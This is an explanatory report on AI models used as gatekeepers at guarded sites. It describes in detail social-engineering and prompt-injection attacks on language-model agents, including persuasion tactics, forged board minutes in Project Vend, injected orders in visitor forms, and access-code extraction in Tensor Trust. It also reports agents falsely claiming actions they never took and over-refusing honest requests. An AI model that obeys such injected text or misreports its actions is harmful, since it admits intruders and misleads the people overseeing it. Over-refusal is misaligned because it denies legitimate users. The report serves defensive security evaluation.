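A second program that checks for synthetic speech might catch the clones. The detector that Hong and colleagues built had an equal error rate of 0.83 per cent on clones from the tools it had trained on, but about 25 per cent on speech from eight other systems. An attacker could choose a tool that the detector hadn't trained on. Vehicle gates are also noisy, and background noise alone raised the error rate to 16 per cent, although training on noisy recordings brought that down to under 3 per cent.

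*AudioTrust* (2025) comes closest to the case of a language model at the door. It tested whether conversational models with audio input would accept a speaker. In one test, which used a cloned voice and the correct passphrase, GPT-4o Audio rejected 83.5 per cent of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 10.5 per cent. Stricter instructions improved every model's results. But the score counts only rejected impostors, so a model that refused everyone would score perfectly. A site would also need to know how often models given the stricter instructions reject real employees.

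*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique imprints and advises anyone weighing voice evidence to consider whether the voice could be synthetic, wherever that is plausible. It is always plausible at a guarded door. A familiar voice can be a reason to look someone up, but it should not count as one of the two identifiers a secure door requires.

### The Army's face recognition lanes

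The US Army has automated part of the identity check at its gates without using conversation. Its Automated Installation Entry system scans credentials and checks them against government records. In 2021 the Army began a trial at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama that let some drivers enter using only facial recognition.

Biometric Update's *U.S. Army trials face biometric access gates to secure Redstone Arsenal* reports that the base automatically enrolled people who already held a military access card in its face-recognition lanes. A camera measured 14 points on the driver's face while the car rolled through at three to five miles an hour. Drivers had to be alone, with no hat or mask and a clear windscreen, and motorcyclists could not use the lanes. These limits make the task much easier than a gatekeeper's, because the system only has to recognise people the Army has already vetted, under conditions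 the Army sets.

If a driver shows no card, the system doesn't have a name to check, so it presumably compares the face with everyone enrolled. That makes errors more likely than when a camera compares a face with the template on one card. If the chance of a false match is one in a million for each comparison and 50,000 people are enrolled, a stranger has about a 5 per cent chance of matching at least one of them. Asking for a card as well would reduce the risk to one in a million, but drivers would have to stop.

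*The Automated Installation Entry (AIE) System* (Li, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the Army called the pilot successful and planned "express lanes" at Fort Bragg and Fort Riley for early 2026. The wider entry system had reached its hundredth site in August 2025, and the Army expected more than 200 within five years, though some of these may not have lanes that use face recognition. A news search in late 2026 found no report on whether the lanes at the two forts had opened.

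Kevin Palgutt, a security specialist in the Army's Office of the Provost Marshal General, told Li that face recognition identifies people much more efficiently than a guard who compares them with a photo on a screen. He may well be right, but the article gives no error rates for either method. He also credits the wider system with much of the drop in crime, about 20 per cent at most bases in its first year, but he offers no comparison that would rule out other causes.

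The Army is keeping its guards, who will learn to operate the system. It wants them to spend the time saved looking for threats, because a face match cannot show whether a driver has come to work or to steal something.

### Judging honesty from voice, face or manner

Guards sometimes stop a visitor because something about them seems wrong, and a gatekeeper with a camera and a microphone could in principle do the same. The Pentagon has been interested in this idea for years, mainly for vetting its own staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has asked for $30.3 million over five years for its Polygraph Next programme (Stanciuc, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, 2026). A polygraph records bodily signs such as breathing and sweating while someone answers questions. Polygraph Next would take readings without touching the person and use AI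 to score them. Congress had not approved the money as of late September 2026.

In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit chose two companies to build prototypes of this technology. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other tracks head movement, skin temperature and the activity of pores. DCSA has also funded research into a credibility score based on tiny eye movements, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*.

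The Pentagon apparently planned at one point to use language models to help judge trustworthiness. Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of loyalty?* (October 2026) reports on declassified slides and earlier official statements about tools that would estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, which the Pentagon was preparing as recently as July. When a reporter asked about criticism of the idea, DCSA replied that its "active research and development" on the polygraph includes no generative AI, large language models or coding of facial expressions. Because the reply covers only current work on one programme, it is unclear whether the agency had tested the methods and found them inadequate, or might return to them.

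Research gives little reason to return to lie detection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quest for Truth* reports that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed remote methods of detecting deception in 2008 and found most of them unproven and none mature. It called voice stress analysis, which looks for signs of lying in the sound of speech, "useless". The polygraph could distinguish lies from truth well above chance in questions about a specific incident, but JASON did not consider it useful for screening. Questioning people at a gate is screening, since no incident has occurred and nearly everyone who arrives is telling the truth.

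That review is old, and sensors and software have improved a great deal since, but measuring someone's pulse more accurately still does not reveal why it is racing. The contractor may be nervous because she is late, because English is her second language or because the guards are armed, while a trained intruder may be calm. More recent commercial claims also rest on thin evidence. The Intercept (2023) reported that an adviser to Converus, which sells an eye-based lie detector, said in 2020 that he did not use it himself because the data were limited and came mostly from one laboratory.

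None of this work tested a language model on visitors at a gate. Given a conversation, a model can easily generate a fluent assessment that the speaker sounds evasive, and a guard may take it seriously. Until someone shows that such assessments are accurate, a site would do better to keep them off the guard's screen.

### What a conversation can add

The content of a visitor's answers is more useful than her manner of speaking, because a site can check facts. If the contractor gives her company, her host's name and the unit she has come to repair, the gatekeeper can find the work order and compare the details. This can reveal that she has named the wrong building or that the work order is for next Tuesday. The gatekeeper can also ask follow-up questions in her own language and send a guard a clear summary. Of the three things a military base has to establish, a conversation helps most with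 the reason for the visit.

Correct answers to a gatekeeper's questions are weak proof of identity because an impostor can learn them. A former colleague may know the host and the job number, and a stolen phone may contain the whole work order. Claims of rank or urgency need checking too, however convincing they sound. The remedy is out-of-band verification, which means checking a claim through a separate channel that the claimant did not supply. The gatekeeper can find the host's number in the site's own directory and place the call, but the host has to confirm the visit.

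A conversation cannot replace a card's response to a cryptographic challenge, a biometric match against a trusted record, or a clearance check in a government database. If the contractor has forgotten her card, the gatekeeper can explain the visitor process and tell staff that she is coming. It should not issue a new card or enrol her face based on an interview alone, because every reader on the site would then accept her as genuine. Either step needs a person who can physically inspect her documents, compare her face with them and call her employer.

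## Persuading the gatekeeper

A visitor who has no valid card and isn't on any list can still try to talk her way in. This works on human guards fairly often, and she can try it on a language model gatekeeper too, because its job is to talk to strangers.

### How impostors persuade people

An attack usually starts before the attacker reaches the gate. Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu (2022), in *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace*, describe attackers who watch a building, search its rubbish and read what its staff post online. They use what they learn to build a pretext, a background story that gives them a reason to be there, and choose a persona to fit it. A guard may hesitate to refuse someone posing as a manager or IT auditor, and may barely notice someone posing as a cleaner or courier.

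The attacker tries to keep the guard from thinking carefully. Psychologists distinguish quick judgements, which rely on rules of thumb, from slow ones, which weigh the evidence. A claim of authority encourages a quick judgement because obeying senior people is usually right, and urgency leaves no time to weigh the evidence. Sympathy makes checking feel unkind, as when a visitor says her child is ill and she only needs to fetch her keys. An attacker who wants something risky may also begin with a harmless request, such as waiting in the lobby out of the rain, and let trust build before asking for more.

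These methods work over the telephone too. When Hewlett-Packard wanted to know who was leaking its board's discussions to the press, its security department hired an outside investigator, who posed as board members and journalists and got phone companies to hand over those people's records. A help desk faces the same problem when a caller claims to be an employee who has lost her password. In both cases the impostor asks for something the real person would be entitled to, so the request itself looks normal.

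People cannot stay alert for long, so organisations rely on set procedures as much as on alertness. A call-back rule, for instance, makes it routine to verify requests through a separate channel. Most of the evidence Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues found on face-to-face attacks came from anecdotes rather than controlled experiments, so nobody can say with much precision how often each trick works on guards.

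### Why a model might give in

Pressure works on a language model even though it has no job to lose or boss to fear. One plausible explanation is its training. People write a great deal about deferring to experts, returning favours and keeping promises, and a model learns those patterns along with the language. Developers then adjust the model using ratings from people, who tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers.

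A model also gets nearly all its information about a visitor from the visitor, unless the site connects it to records, cameras or a telephone. A human guard may remember that someone repaired the cooling unit last week, or see that the contractor's van has no tools in it.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested whether familiar persuasion techniques work on a model. They held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Half the conversations used one of seven techniques, and the other half used a similar message without it. The techniques raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent. Compliance with the insult request rose from 13 to 85 per cent when the user told the model it had only 60 seconds to help, and from 19 to 100 per cent when the user first asked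 for a milder insult.

The team then ran a stricter test on newer models that reason before they answer (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent.

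| Technique | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting agreement to an easier request first | 47% | 83% |
| Claiming to be family | 23% | 45% |
| Claiming that others do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Flattery | 19% | 26% |
| Returning a favour | 24% | 31% |

The models' reasoning sometimes described the user as trying to flatter them. The newer models resisted better than GPT-4o mini had, but the two studies are not directly comparable because the later one left out the insult, which was an easier request. Each technique's results also depend on the researchers' wording, so the table is a poor guide to which technique works best in general.

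The developers had trained the models to refuse these requests from anyone, but a gatekeeper has to open the door for the right people. An impostor therefore only has to make her request look like an ordinary one, which is probably easier than persuading a model to break a general prohibition.

### The SEA benchmark

The largest test of whether a stranger can talk an AI agent into taking a harmful action involves money and private data rather than entry to a site. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of a personal assistant with access to more than 30 simulated applications, including ones for payments, messages, work and travel. The attacker, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed a human-written script and adjusted its approach as the assistant replied. In one script, it posed as the owner's mother, said his father was in hospital, and asked for $50 for parking before moving on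 to larger sums.

The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. They cover five scenarios in each of eight areas of life, with each scenario set at four levels of difficulty. The last column below gives a rough equivalent at a gate.

| Level | What the attacker knows | What happens if the agent checks | At a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Relatives and records contradict the story | A vague story, and a host who answers the phone |
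| 2 | Names and basic details | Relatives and records contradict the story | The right host's name, and a host who answers |
| 3 | Detailed private records | Nobody answers, and searches find nothing | The right job number, and a host who cannot be reached |
| 4 | Detailed private records | Accomplices confirm the story | An accomplice who answers the host's phone |

He and colleagues measured five things: how much the agent lost, what share of the attacker's checkable claims it checked, how many rounds of conversation passed before it recognised the attack and kept refusing, the attack success rate, and how often the agent reported an action it had not taken. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent made any unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information.

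The team tested eleven models, but tested GPT-6 only in Chinese. The table shows some of the Chinese results, including those for two models with extra safety instructions and one that the team retrained. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct it.

| Model | Attack success | Attack success with prompt injection | Claims checked | False reports of actions, in 160 tasks |
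|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 9.5% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 15.8% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 195 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 15.3% | 187 |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 221 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 9.9% | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained | 38.8% | 51.3% | 24.7% | 37 |

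The attacker persuaded GPT-6 in 27 of its 160 tasks. From this sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 12 and 23 per cent, so GPT-6 may be no harder to persuade than GPT-5.4. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was persuaded in most tasks even at the first level, where the attacker knew almost nothing and one call to the real relative would have shown that the story was false.

Every model checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked. The agents' instructions already required them to verify suspicious requests through independent channels, so the instruction alone was clearly not enough. GPT-6 did well mostly by being cautious, which gives some protection, but a cautious gatekeeper that checks nothing cannot tell an honest visitor from a well-prepared impostor.

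Attacks succeeded much more often from the third level up, where the agent could no longer reach anyone who would contradict the story. He et al. conclude that open channels for checking are the main defence. They are probably right, but the harder levels also gave the attacker better information and a longer series of requests, so the test does not isolate the effect of the channels. At the fourth level, even diligent checking could fail. In one English conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, but accomplices confirmed the story each time and the model made six payments totalling $6,550.

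The effect of language was large and differed between models. The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1 per cent in Chinese to 43.1 per cent in English, while the rate for Gemini 3.1 fell from 52.5 to 38.8 per cent. In the workplace scenarios, which rely on the kind of authority a visitor might claim at a gate, the average rose from 31.7 to 65.0 per cent. Vendors advertise gate systems that work in ten languages. An impostor may be able to pick the language in which the model is weakest, so a site would need to test every language it offers.

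The benchmark used only text and simulated applications, and a different attacker might have found other weaknesses. The conversations often ran to dozens of rounds, and a site could cut a visitor off sooner. But some of the results are relevant to how a site should test a gatekeeper. The best set of attack scripts written by language models succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 31.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 84.3 per cent for the scripts written by people. A vendor that relied on machine-written tests could badly underestimate the risk.

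### Actions that never happened

In many conversations the agent reported doing something it had not done, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such reports in 160 Chinese tasks, but only three in 40 conversations with honest requests. Although the honest conversations were probably shorter, the gap is wide enough to suggest that pressure from an attacker causes these reports.

A false report of this kind is a nuisance at a shop or a bank, but at a guarded door it could keep anyone from responding to an intruder. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses a suspicious visitor and writes in its log that it has alerted the response force when it has not. A supervisor who reads the log will think help is on its way, and the visitor can walk round to the next entrance. The benchmark would count this as a successful defence because the attacker did not get what she asked for. A site should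 therefore check the alarm system's own records to confirm that an alarm went out, and ignore what the model writes about it.

### What a safety prompt changed

The benchmark's safety prompt added five rules, such as checking the requester's identity through an independent channel before any payment and never letting urgency override a check. On the Chinese tasks, it cut GPT-5.4's attack success rate from 18.1 to 0.6 per cent, or one task in 160. That rate is still about sixty times the limit for doors at intelligence facilities, a limit that covers only ordinary use.

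The improvement disappeared when the attacker added prompt injection, which raised the rate with the safety prompt to 45.0 per cent. In English, the safety prompt lowered the rate from 43.1 to 16.3 per cent without injection, but it made almost no difference with injection (72.5 per cent without the prompt and 70.6 per cent with it).

GPT-5.4 also kept its rate low by refusing honest people. With the safety prompt, it turned down 55 per cent of legitimate Chinese requests, up from 45 per cent, even though every one would have passed a check. GLM-5 responded more usefully, checking about twice as many claims as before and still carrying out 90 per cent of honest requests, nearly all of them after checking. But attackers still succeeded against it in more than a third of tasks, and its false reports of actions rose from 187 to 221.

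### Recognising a false story in time

A model can also act as an adviser that watches a conversation and warns the person who has to decide. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this role on 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. Each model saw the conversation one stage at a time. At every stage it chose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop, and named any part of the story that had failed.

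The four conditions for a safe rental also apply to the contractor at the gate. She must be who she says she is and have authority to act for her company. The company must have a job at this site. Independent evidence must support both of these claims. Finally, the request must go through the proper route, so that a valid work order for the plant room does not get her into the records room.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3 per cent of the scams and in only one of the 60 honest conversations. GPT-4o intervened in 55.4 per cent of scams and 20 per cent of honest conversations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, intervened at least as often in honest conversations (31.7 per cent) as in scams (24.2 per cent), so its warnings carried no useful information. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. None of the five openly approved a harmful request, so all of them would have passed a test for open approval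 alone.

In all nine of Claude's misses, the person was genuine, or at least plausible, but had no connection to the particular property. At a gate, this would be a real technician from a real cooling company that has no work at the site. Even when Claude intervened in these cases, it correctly identified the problem in only 16 of 60. Misidentifying the problem leads to the wrong check. For example, if the gatekeeper suspects that the technician is lying about her employer, it will ring the company, which will truthfully confirm that she works there.

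The scammers' messages in this test were fixed in advance, whereas a visitor at a gate can change her story when she hears which part the gatekeeper doubts. The 96.3 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that a capable model can recognise a suspicious story, but much weaker evidence that it would resist persuasion by the person telling it.

### Turning one agreement into another

A gatekeeper may also deal with other software, such as a contractor's booking agent that asks it to admit a technician. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, used 1,260 simulated episodes to study how one agent can mislead another. The agent under test had agreed to help prepare a short briefing. A second agent then asked it to release the briefing to outsiders, which the user had not approved.

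In one comparison, 60 pairs of episodes had the same earlier agreement and the same request for release. In one episode of each pair, the second agent also cited the earlier agreement as a reason to go ahead. This raised the share of episodes in which the first agent asked for the unauthorised release from 43.3 to 96.7 per cent. The first agent got the facts in the briefing right throughout and was wrong only about what it had permission to do.

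Without approval, the agent asked for the unauthorised release in all 60 episodes, whether or not the other agent claimed authority. Because the rate could not go any higher, the test could hardly have shown whether a claim of authority increases it.

In another part of the study, the violation rate rose from 47.5 to 76.25 per cent when the agent was shown where each report came from. Giving it trusted checks of the evidence and explicit instructions about the limits of its permission brought the rate down to 15 per cent. A gatekeeper could likewise confuse authentication with authorisation and let a contractor in only because it has confirmed who she is.

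Boots tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two invented tasks with a limited range of wording, so its percentages are weak evidence of how a larger model would behave at a gate. But the two halves of each pair were very similar, so the comparison still shows that just a reminder of an earlier agreement can change what an agent does when its permissions have not changed.

### A shop that staff talked out of its rules

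In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff talked the agent, called Claudius, into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away. An employee pointed out that almost every customer was getting a staff discount. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

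Yet Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. This is probably because developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the shop's prices appeared only in Claudius's instructions and notes. The same would be true of a site's own rules, such as who may enter a building after six o'clock, so a model's record of refusing dangerous requests is a poor guide to how firmly it will enforce them.

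In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius an AI supervisor. *Project Vend* (2025), the follow-up report, says that discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The supervisor ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Making Claudius follow set procedures helped more, but staff still found ways round the controls. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was now the chief executive.

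Journalists at the Wall Street Journal did more damage. According to To Vima, a Greek newspaper that carried Joanna Stern's report for the Journal, the first version of the agent kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told the agent it had broken that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

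The second version, with its supervisor, resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and false minutes of a board meeting that suspended the supervisor's powers. Claudius passed on the news, the supervisor eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

The forged minutes resemble what an impostor might bring to a gate, since they looked official and appeared to show approval from someone senior. Neither agent had a reliable way to check with the real board. The losses are weaker evidence of how well a model would guard a door, because the journalists had weeks, the stakes were low, and the agent had fewer safeguards than the Claude models Anthropic offers to the public. The models were also older than those available in late 2026.

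### A contractor with an emergency

Suppose a woman arrives at nine in the evening and says she has come to repair the cooling unit. She says the server room is overheating and the equipment will fail within twenty minutes. She also says the facilities supervisor has approved her entry by phone, and she offers his mobile number. The gatekeeper can check nearly all of these claims.

| Her claim | Where to check it | What the check leaves open |
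|---|---|---|
| She works for the cooling company | The company's dispatcher, on the number in the site's contract | Whether she is the person the dispatcher names |
| The company has a job here tonight | The site's work orders | Whether someone entered a false order |
| The room is overheating | The temperature sensors or the engineer on duty | Whether she caused the fault |
| The supervisor approved her entry | The supervisor, on the number in the site's directory | Whether someone else has his phone |
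| The supervisor has the power to approve it | The site's access rules | Whether the rules are up to date |

A visitor who says she is a contractor responding to an emergency may well be describing a real one. Montañez Rodriguez and colleagues describe attackers who cause a fault and then arrive offering to repair it. A high reading from the temperature sensor would support her story, but it wouldn't show that she is a contractor.

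Suppose the gatekeeper makes none of these checks and only asks questions. The visitor names her company and her host correctly because she has read both on a stolen phone, and she fluently explains what is wrong with the unit. The gatekeeper finds her story consistent and opens the outer gate so she can wait in the loading bay. A few minutes later she says that it has already let her onto the site, that the supervisor has approved the visit, and that the equipment is about to fail. The gatekeeper unlocks the door and reports that it has informed the supervisor, although it has sent no message.

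The main mistake was to treat a consistent story as evidence that she was honest. A correct answer is evidence only to the extent that honest visitors give it more often than impostors do. If 95 per cent of honest contractors and 90 per cent of prepared impostors can name the host, a correct name multiplies the odds that she is honest by 95/90, or about 1.06. Five such answers, even if independent, would multiply the odds by only about 1.3. Looking up a work order gives much stronger evidence than a long interview. If 95 per cent of honest contractors have a matching work order and only 5 per cent of impostors do, finding one multiplies the odds by 19.

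Calling the mobile number she offered would not help either, because an accomplice could answer it. If the supervisor does not pick up on the number in the directory, the gatekeeper should treat the visit as unapproved, even if time seems short. The site can still respond to the overheating room by sending its own engineer, or by having a guard check her documents and escort her to the unit. Either option takes a few minutes, and a site that cannot spare that time in an emergency should arrange cover in advance.

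### Whether a model would do better than a guard

A model does not get tired, whereas a human guard who has seen nobody for hours may wave someone through at four in the morning. But a model can become easier to persuade over a long conversation, which helps an impostor who can keep talking. One journalist needed more than 140 messages to persuade the AI agent Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. Anthropic and its partner suggested that the accumulated messages and instructions may have made the agent lose track of its rules. A site can reduce this risk by limiting the length of each conversation and passing unresolved cases to a person.

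Developers can also retrain a model. In the SEA benchmark study, He et al. had GPT-5.4 invent attacks and try them on Qwen3-8B, which they rewarded for checking claims and penalised for risky actions. Retraining cut the attack success rate on the Chinese tasks from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent, and the model's false reports of actions from 120 to 37. The model still completed 87.5 per cent of honest requests, mostly after checking them. Montañez Rodriguez et al. cite a study in which training reduced the share of people who fell for social engineering from 62.5 to 37 per cent. The tests were different, but after training, the model's attack success rate and the share of people fooled were both still above a third.

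Retraining a model has practical advantages over training guards, because the improvement reaches every door at once and is not lost when a guard resigns. But more training is not always better. On a smaller set of tasks, the attack success rate fell to a low of 40 per cent after five rounds of training, then rose to 45 per cent after seven.

A model may already be better than many people at some parts of the job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 231 of 240 scams with one false alarm, which few guards would likely match, at least when the scammer cannot reply. But neither the SEA benchmark nor the study by Boots included people for comparison, and no published test has sent the same impostors to a guard and a model at the same door. GAO's undercover investigators got past the guards at every site they tried in 2000, so a model could do better than those guards and still admit many impostors.

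## Instructions hidden in what the gatekeeper reads, sees and hears

In prompt injection, an attacker puts words in front of the model, as text, an image or speech, and the model treats them as an order from its employer. The attack can work without giving the model any reason to open the door. An impostor's false story contains claims that the site can check, such as the name of a host, but an injected order may contain none.

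### Why a visitor's words can pass for orders

Each time the contractor speaks, ordinary software assembles one long text for the model. The site's instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first. Records such as tonight's work orders may follow, and then the conversation so far. The software adds markers to show where each part begins and where it came from, and cuts the whole text into tokens. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is:

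P(next token | site's instructions, records, visitor's words)

The model processes the site's instructions and the visitor's words together, in the same calculation. No step identifies who wrote a passage and stops an unauthorised author from affecting the answer. The markers that separate instructions from visitors' words are also tokens, and the model has learned what they usually mean only from examples.

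*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types part of a database command into a form that asks for a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. Language models have no such enforced boundary between instructions and the other text they read.

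A gatekeeper can't ignore every instruction from a visitor either. It should speak Spanish if the contractor asks, but refuse if she asks it to read out the visitor list. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by their source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work at OpenAI in 2024. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the earlier conversation and the output of any tools the model uses. A model can learn this ranking well, but only as a habit that sometimes fails.

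### Where an injected order can come from

In direct injection, the visitor says or types the order herself, while in indirect injection the order reaches the model through something it reads, sees or hears while working.

| Source | Who could plant an order there | When |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The visitor | At the gate |
| Visitor form | Anyone who can open the site's registration page | Days earlier |
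| Calendar entry | Anyone who can send an employee an invitation | Days earlier |
| Delivery note | The sender, or anyone who handled the parcel | Before the driver arrives |
| Badge or sign | Whoever printed it | Any time before the camera sees it |
| Sound | Anyone near the microphone, or a phone playing a recording | At the gate |

Indirect injection is harder to notice because the attacker doesn't need to be there. An honest courier could hand over a delivery note in which someone else has planted an instruction, and a guard watching him would see nothing odd. The attack is also easy to repeat, since an attacker can submit 200 slightly different visitor forms without facing anyone.

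An injected order can make the gatekeeper open a door it should keep shut or disclose a secret, such as a door code, the visitor list or its own instructions. An intruder who uses a stolen code may leave no trace of the disclosure at the door, since a keypad accepts that code like any other. A stolen visitor list gives an intruder the names and appointments that make a false story convincing.

### A game with "access granted" as the prize

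The public experiment that most resembles a guarded door is *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), an online game. Players wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer "access granted" only when someone entered a secret code. Other players, who could see neither the instructions nor the code, made more than 126,000 attempts to get the same answer.

Players couldn't defend themselves by telling the model to refuse everyone, because the right code had to keep working.

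Attackers won in two ways. In hijacking, they got the model to grant access without the code. In extraction, they got it to reveal the code, or enough hints to guess it, and then entered it as a legitimate user would. Many defenders made extraction possible by writing the code into the model's instructions.

Over nine weeks, players moved from plain requests to role-play, then to a rare word fragment that disrupted this particular model. Each trick spread because players could see which attacks had worked against their own accounts and try them on other players.

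Toyer and colleagues then built a test from 775 hijacking cases and 569 extraction cases and ran it on other models of the time. The refusals of correct codes described below come from the hijacking part of that test.

| Model | Granted access to an attacker | Revealed the code | Refused the correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16% | 31% | 18% |
| Claude 2 | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 50% | 82% | 55% |
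| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 34% | 55% | 81% |

These rates overstate the danger from an ordinary attack, because the test includes only attacks that fooled at least two of three reference models. The refusals may also look worse than they would in practice, because the test used instructions that had worked on the reference models, while a developer would write instructions to suit its own model.

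An attack success rate can be misleading on its own. The smaller Llama 2 was hijacked less often than the larger version, but it also refused four out of five people who had the right code. One of its replies called it unethical to turn someone away over a password. A Claude model that was told it was a security system replied that it was really a chatbot named Claude.

Some models revealed secrets while refusing requests. The Llama 2 models tended to explain their refusals at length and sometimes included parts of their instructions. A gatekeeper that tells a visitor exactly why she can't come in may help her work out what to say next time.

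Marking which text came from the player and which from the game didn't solve the problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo already had separate markers for the two, and changing how the game used them made little difference. Players also found that a string resembling one of the service's markers could cause errors in the software around the model, so a site has to secure that software too.

### What the defences cost honest visitors

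Gandalf is a similar game in which players try to get a password out of a language model. Lakera, which sells protection against these attacks, runs the game. Pfister and colleagues, who work at Lakera, collected 279,000 attacks and compared them with messages from ordinary users.

They argue that a test should count attackers as well as messages. Suppose an attacker sends 50 messages and the last one works. Only 2 per cent of her messages succeeded, but she got what she came for. Their measure of security is the share of attackers who never succeed, and their simplest measure of usefulness is the share of honest conversations that the defences never interrupt. If *Q* is security, *R* is usefulness and *λ* is the weight that the owner gives to usefulness, the value of a defence is

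*V* = (1 − *λ*)*Q* + *λR*.

Suppose one defence stops 99 per cent of attackers but interrupts 20 per cent of honest conversations, while another stops 90 per cent and interrupts 1 per cent. Each can be scored by a weighted average of the share of attackers stopped and the share of honest conversations left uninterrupted. With equal weights, the second defence scores higher (0.945 against 0.895). If security counts for nine-tenths of the total, the first does (0.971 against 0.909). This formula suits an office reception better than a classified room, because it lets uninterrupted conversations make up for a successful intrusion. A sensitive site would first set the highest intrusion rate it could accept, then compare the defences that meet that limit on usefulness.

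Small errors also add up over a conversation. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest messages will interrupt nearly 10 per cent of honest conversations of ten messages. Adding a second filter and blocking any message that either one flags would catch more attacks but also stop more honest people.

Pfister and colleagues also found that strict instructions can make a model less useful even when it refuses nothing. Its answers may become shorter or worse, and counting refusals would not reveal this. At a gate, a lost driver might get an answer so vague that he goes to the wrong entrance.

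Their results favour giving the model a narrow task, combining different kinds of defence, and becoming stricter with someone who keeps triggering warnings. A gatekeeper's task is easier to keep narrow because it has little reason to discuss anything except the visit. Becoming stricter works only if the site can recognise a visitor who returns the next day or submits another form under another name.

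### From the access-code test to models that reason

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used a version of the access-code task in a broader test of the instruction hierarchy. They also planted orders in tool outputs, which is how an order in a visitor form would reach a gatekeeper. The table gives scores for six of the 13 models they tested. Higher is better for every score.

| Model | Access-code task with no attack | Resisted hijacking | Kept the code secret | Did its task despite an order in a tool's output |
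|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 91.2% | 96.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 70.3% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.6% | 46.6% | 60.1% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.8% | 24.4% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| Mistral Large | 97.7% | 23.9% | 18.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 97.5% | 36.8% | 34.7% | 46.0% |

A site that tested these six models only on honest visitors would have judged them all nearly perfect. GPT-4o resisted attacks best, probably because OpenAI had trained it on the hierarchy, but orders in tool output still misled it more than a third of the time. Larger models were not reliably better, and results depended on how strictly the researchers worded the instructions.

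Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran the attacks from Tensor Trust on newer open models that can reason before answering. The attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 74 per cent of the time without reasoning and 56 per cent with it. Against the newer and larger Qwen3.6-35B, they succeeded 34 per cent of the time without reasoning and 13 per cent with it. Extra training, combined with a prompt reminding the models of the hierarchy and some general safety rules, lowered the rates to 33 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 7 per cent for Qwen3.6-35B.

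The training used about 7,200 examples, none of them about security. Half contained a simple conflict between instructions, such as a system prompt that required highlighted passages and a user who asked for no special formatting. The models apparently learned something general about whose instructions come first. The training also helped in longer conversations, where Qwen3-8B's score for handling conflicts rose from 41 to 85 per cent.

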